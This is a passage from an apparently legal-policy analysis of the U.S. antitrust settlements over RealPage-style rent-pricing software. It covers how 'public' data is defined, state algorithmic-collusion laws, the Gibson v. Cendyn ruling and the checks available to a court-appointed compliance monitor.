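The government's settlements with individual landlords start from a stricter rule than the RealPage judgment. The proposed judgment for Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, forbids it to use software trained on other owners' nonpublic data of any age. But the U.S. Department of Justice added an exception for software that complies with the RealPage judgment. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina issued its *Final Judgment* (2026) in Greystar's case in March. The later proposed judgment for Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes, has the same exception, so either company can use software that meets the looser RealPage standard.

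### Whose data a property manager has

A public-information rule lets an agent use its owner's data, but property managers like Willow Bridge set rents for many owners. If two Willow Bridge clients own neighbouring buildings, the company's files contain the signed rents for both. Treating those files as one owner's data would let the two clients coordinate through their manager.

The Willow Bridge judgment avoids this by separating data according to who owns the building. Willow Bridge's own pricing software must not combine private data from different owners when it recommends a rent. The Justice Department explains that competing owners should not gain access to each other's data just because they use the same manager.

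The training rule for this software is slightly narrower. Willow Bridge must not pool different owners' rents, discounts, occupancy or other pricing terms, but the list does not mention enquiries from prospective tenants. Even with these rules on software, an employee who manages both neighbouring buildings would still know what the tenants in each one pay.

### Terms that go beyond data

Several parts of the RealPage judgment regulate how the software works, whatever data it uses. For example, if the software can recommend rents above the top of its price range, it must let landlords allow recommendations equally far below the bottom. Suppose competitors' advertised rents give a range of 1,800 to 2,200 dollars. A landlord that allows recommendations up to 5 percent above the range, or 2,310 dollars, must also be able to allow them down to 5 percent below it, or 1,710 dollars.

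Limits on daily changes must be symmetrical too, and the landlord must choose them. RealPage must not lower a building's target number of leases, a change that could raise the recommended rent by making fewer flats available. When a type of flat reaches its target occupancy, RealPage may use only the building's own information to determine how much the recommended rent goes up. RealPage also must not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

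These terms remove features that favoured higher rents, but they do not stop landlords from following one another's rents. The software can still calculate the range from competitors' advertised rents, so if all those rents go up, the range does too.

The judgments for Greystar and Willow Bridge also bar each company from agreeing with a competing owner or manager to use a particular pricing program. In Harrington's model of hotels, this kind of agreement gave the supplier a reason to raise every subscriber's average price. This ban therefore addresses a danger that a public-information rule would not.

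### Three versions of "public"

The government's definition of public data changed between August 2025 and July 2026.

| | Greystar, August 2025 | RealPage, November 2025 | Willow Bridge, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information that can be public** | Asking rents, publicly offered discounts, amenities and availability | Anything the general public can readily get | Anything the general public can readily get |
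| **What a landlord tells someone who seems to be a prospective renter about rent, discounts, amenities or availability** | Public | Public | Public |
| **Sensitive information from a competitor, or from a landlord in RealPage's case** | Not public | Public only if the general public can also readily get it | Public only if the general public can also readily get it |
| **Information sold by subscription** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The subscription alone does not make it private |

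The Greystar definition depends partly on how the company got the information. If a competitor told Greystar a rent that it also posted on its own website, the wording would seem to make that rent private. The later definitions avoid this odd result because they depend on whether the public could have found the same information. That makes them easier to apply to software, since a stored number looks the same whether it came from a website or a phone call. But they also let a company defend a private conversation by showing that the facts were publicly available.

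None of the three definitions depends on whether renters use the information, although publishing petrol prices in Germany helped drivers most where they used the published prices. The definitions also don't limit how fast software may collect public data, or how much.

### Listings, calls, subscriptions and old models

Automatically collected listings are the easiest to classify. An advertised rent is public under all three definitions, even when a program copies thousands of listings every hour. The program can also infer facts that no landlord has published. If a building advertises 12 flats on Monday and 9 on Friday, with no new listings, it has probably let three. A landlord's own occupancy records would be private, but the judgments do not clearly forbid software from estimating occupancy from public listings. The estimate would not show whether the tenants had negotiated a discount.

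The definitions of public data cover what a landlord tells any person who "reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter", and they do not require the caller to be sincere. A competitor's employee who pretends to be looking for a flat could therefore argue that the asking rent he is given is public. A 100-dollar discount that the leasing agent offered him might count as public too, even if no other caller would get it. The wording requires a natural person, so information given to a chatbot making the same enquiry would not count as public under this part of the definition.

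RealPage itself would have less freedom to make such calls. Its definition of public information excludes sensitive information from landlords unless the public can also readily get it. RealPage could probably use a rent that the landlord quotes to everyone, but a discount negotiated with one caller would be much harder to defend. To enforce this distinction, an investigator might have to find out what the landlord would have told other callers.

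The clause on subscriptions makes sense for a service that gathers advertised rents from hundreds of websites. Its customers pay to save time, and anyone could still look up each rent for free. But a service that sold rents from signed leases only to landlords would fail the main test, because the general public could not readily get that data.

A database of signed rents that anyone may buy for $50,000 a year is difficult to classify as public or private. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote that a paid subscription does not "on its own" make information nonpublic, so a court could still decide that the price puts the database out of the public's reach. The European Commission's test is whether customers and competitors can get information with equal ease and at equal cost. This test suggests more clearly that the database is not public, because a renter choosing one flat would have no sensible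 reason to pay that much, while a large landlord might.

Old private data can also remain in a model. Suppose a model learns from several landlords' expired leases that tenants rarely leave over a 3 percent rent increase but often leave over a 6 percent one. When it later recommends a rent to one landlord, it uses only that landlord's records and public data, but it still relies on how the other landlords' tenants behaved. The RealPage judgment allows this if the leases were old enough, but the strict rule does not.

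Even retraining a model on one landlord's own data may not remove the influence of the old software. If RealPage's recommendations raised a landlord's rents for five years, those rents are now part of the landlord's own data. The U.S. Department of Justice lets Greystar keep using the rents it charged while it used RealPage, but bars other data derived from competitors' private records. A new program that starts from those rents might take a long time to learn how much the landlord could gain by charging less, especially if it rarely tries lower rents.

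### Laws that do not stop at private data

The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, comes closest to a general public-information rule. It would ban pricing algorithms that use or were trained on nonpublic competitor data, but firms could still use competitors' posted prices. Unlike the RealPage judgment, it has no general exception for training data that are a year old.

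California took a different approach in AB 325, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The law covers pricing methods that two or more people use and that rely on "competitor data", without limiting that term to private data. A person who uses or supplies such a method breaks the law only if that person is also part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerces someone into adopting a recommended price or term. AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent action.

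New York's law, also signed in October 2025, applies only to rental housing. It targets software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law does not exempt public information. It applies to suppliers and landlords who know, or recklessly ignore, that the software performs this coordinating role.

| Rule | Does it reach public data about rivals? | What else does it require? |
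|---|---|---|
| RealPage judgment | Not in general | Nothing, but it binds only RealPage |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (proposed) | No | Nothing beyond using or distributing the algorithm |
| California's AB 325 | Yes | A shared pricing method, plus conspiracy or coercion |
| New York's rental law | Yes | Software with a coordinating role, plus knowledge or recklessness |

RealPage sued New York in November 2025, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting advice based on lawful public information. This objection is stronger against New York's law than against a ban on private data. Anyone may read an advertised rent and tell a landlord what to charge in response, and RealPage argues that software should have the same freedom. The state's best answer is that it is regulating coordination between competitors, and that antitrust law already forbids price fixing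 even though people do it by talking. That answer is weaker if the law also covers software that gives each landlord independent advice.

California's law carries less of this risk because it requires conspiracy or coercion. But that requirement also makes it less useful against learning agents, which can reach high prices without either.

### Why the absence of pooled data mattered in *Gibson v. Cendyn*

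Federal antitrust law is also harder to use against pricing software when competitors share no private data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued the hotels and their pricing software supplier, Cendyn. The guests first claimed that the hotels had conspired with one another through Cendyn. After a trial judge dismissed the case, they dropped that claim and argued on appeal that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together restrained competition.

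The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this argument in August 2025, viewing the contracts as ordinary purchases of a service. The hotels could refuse the recommended prices, and the contracts did not limit how they competed with each other. The guests did not claim on appeal that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another.

If the software had pooled the hotels' private data, the guests could have argued that each contract was part of an exchange of information between competitors, as the government argued against RealPage. Without that argument, the guests could point only to competing hotels' purchases of the same software and an alleged rise in prices. The decision gives suppliers a strong reason to keep each customer's data separate, but it doesn't make shared software lawful in every case, since plaintiffs can still try to prove that competitors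 agreed to use it together.

The American Antitrust Institute, which supported the guests in the appeal, believes that shared pricing rules can be illegal even without shared data. It imagines RealPage recommending a 20 percent increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord might feel safe raising rents by 10 percent because it expects that its competitors got similar advice. The RealPage judgment would not clearly prevent this if the recommendations used no private data.

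The example does not explain why RealPage would recommend the increase. As in Harrington's model, it might have no reason to unless the landlords had agreed to subscribe together. Landlords would also have to believe that their competitors would follow the recommendation, which is more likely if they have seen those competitors follow earlier ones.

### What a monitor can check

The RealPage judgment provides for a monitor, whom the government selects and RealPage pays. The monitor can inspect the software's code, interview employees, and obtain documents that show how RealPage trains its models and calculates rents. The monitor must also send the government a written report every year, which the public will not normally see.

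The runtime rule is the easiest to check. A monitor with access to the code could trace every data source the software reads. The monitor could also run the software twice, changing only a rival's signed rent from 1,850 dollars to 1,650. If the recommendation changes, the software is using private data. Records of past recommendations would help show whether customers were using the version the monitor had tested.

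The monitor needs to see the training data to check the training rule. It can look for leases that are too recent, rents in the wrong model, and location codes smaller than a state. The finished model is much weaker evidence, because its parameters do not show which records produced them. If RealPage keeps the data and the exact training procedure, the monitor could retrain the model. Getting the same result would be good evidence that RealPage had not left forbidden records out of the files it handed over.

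Data that landlords enter by hand are harder to police. The software might record that someone entered $1,850 as a rival's rent, but not whether the number came from a website or from the rival's manager. RealPage's pricing advisers, who help landlords use the software, must swear that they have not passed on private data. A compliance officer must attend the company's meetings with landlords or send someone else trained in antitrust law. These measures depend on people reporting violations honestly.

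The monitor serves for three years, and the government can extend that term by up to 18 months. The judgment can last for seven years. The government can inspect the code itself throughout. During the first five years, it may also ask the court for stronger terms if the judgment has not fully corrected the violations alleged in the complaint.

Landlords that use other companies' software face lighter checks. Pinnacle, a large property manager that settled in September 2026, must get its supplier to certify that the software follows the rules. The Justice Department says Pinnacle needs a monitor only if it lacks this certificate or the court finds a violation. The government can still inspect Pinnacle's documents and interview its staff.

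None of these checks requires anyone to measure whether rents are too high. The American Antitrust Institute asked the government to keep tracking rents in the affected cities and to reopen the case if they stay above the competitive level. That would help, because RealPage could pass every check on its data while landlords kept charging high rents.

### What the judgment leaves lawful

RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department offers less protection than the company's lawyer suggested. The lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the government had been willing to "bless the legality" of RealPage's product changes, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. But the Justice Department wrote that limits on private data depend on the facts of each industry, and the judgment does not decide claims that renters or states bring.

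Several states have told the court that their claims against RealPage should continue (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters have settled their claims, and Strupp (2026) reported in November that a federal court had approved the agreement (*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

Under the judgment, competing landlords may still use the same software, and that software may read every advertised rent in the city. Landlords may also match a competitor's advertised rent as soon as it changes. The judgment does not limit how often they change their rents or require their software to test lower ones.

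It also does not apply to landlords that build their own learning agents. Two such agents could learn to keep rents high just by reading each other's advertised rents, as Q-learning agents did with posted prices in simulations. They would need no private data, common supplier, agreement or coercion, so neither the proposed federal ban on nonpublic competitor data nor California's AB 325 would stop them.
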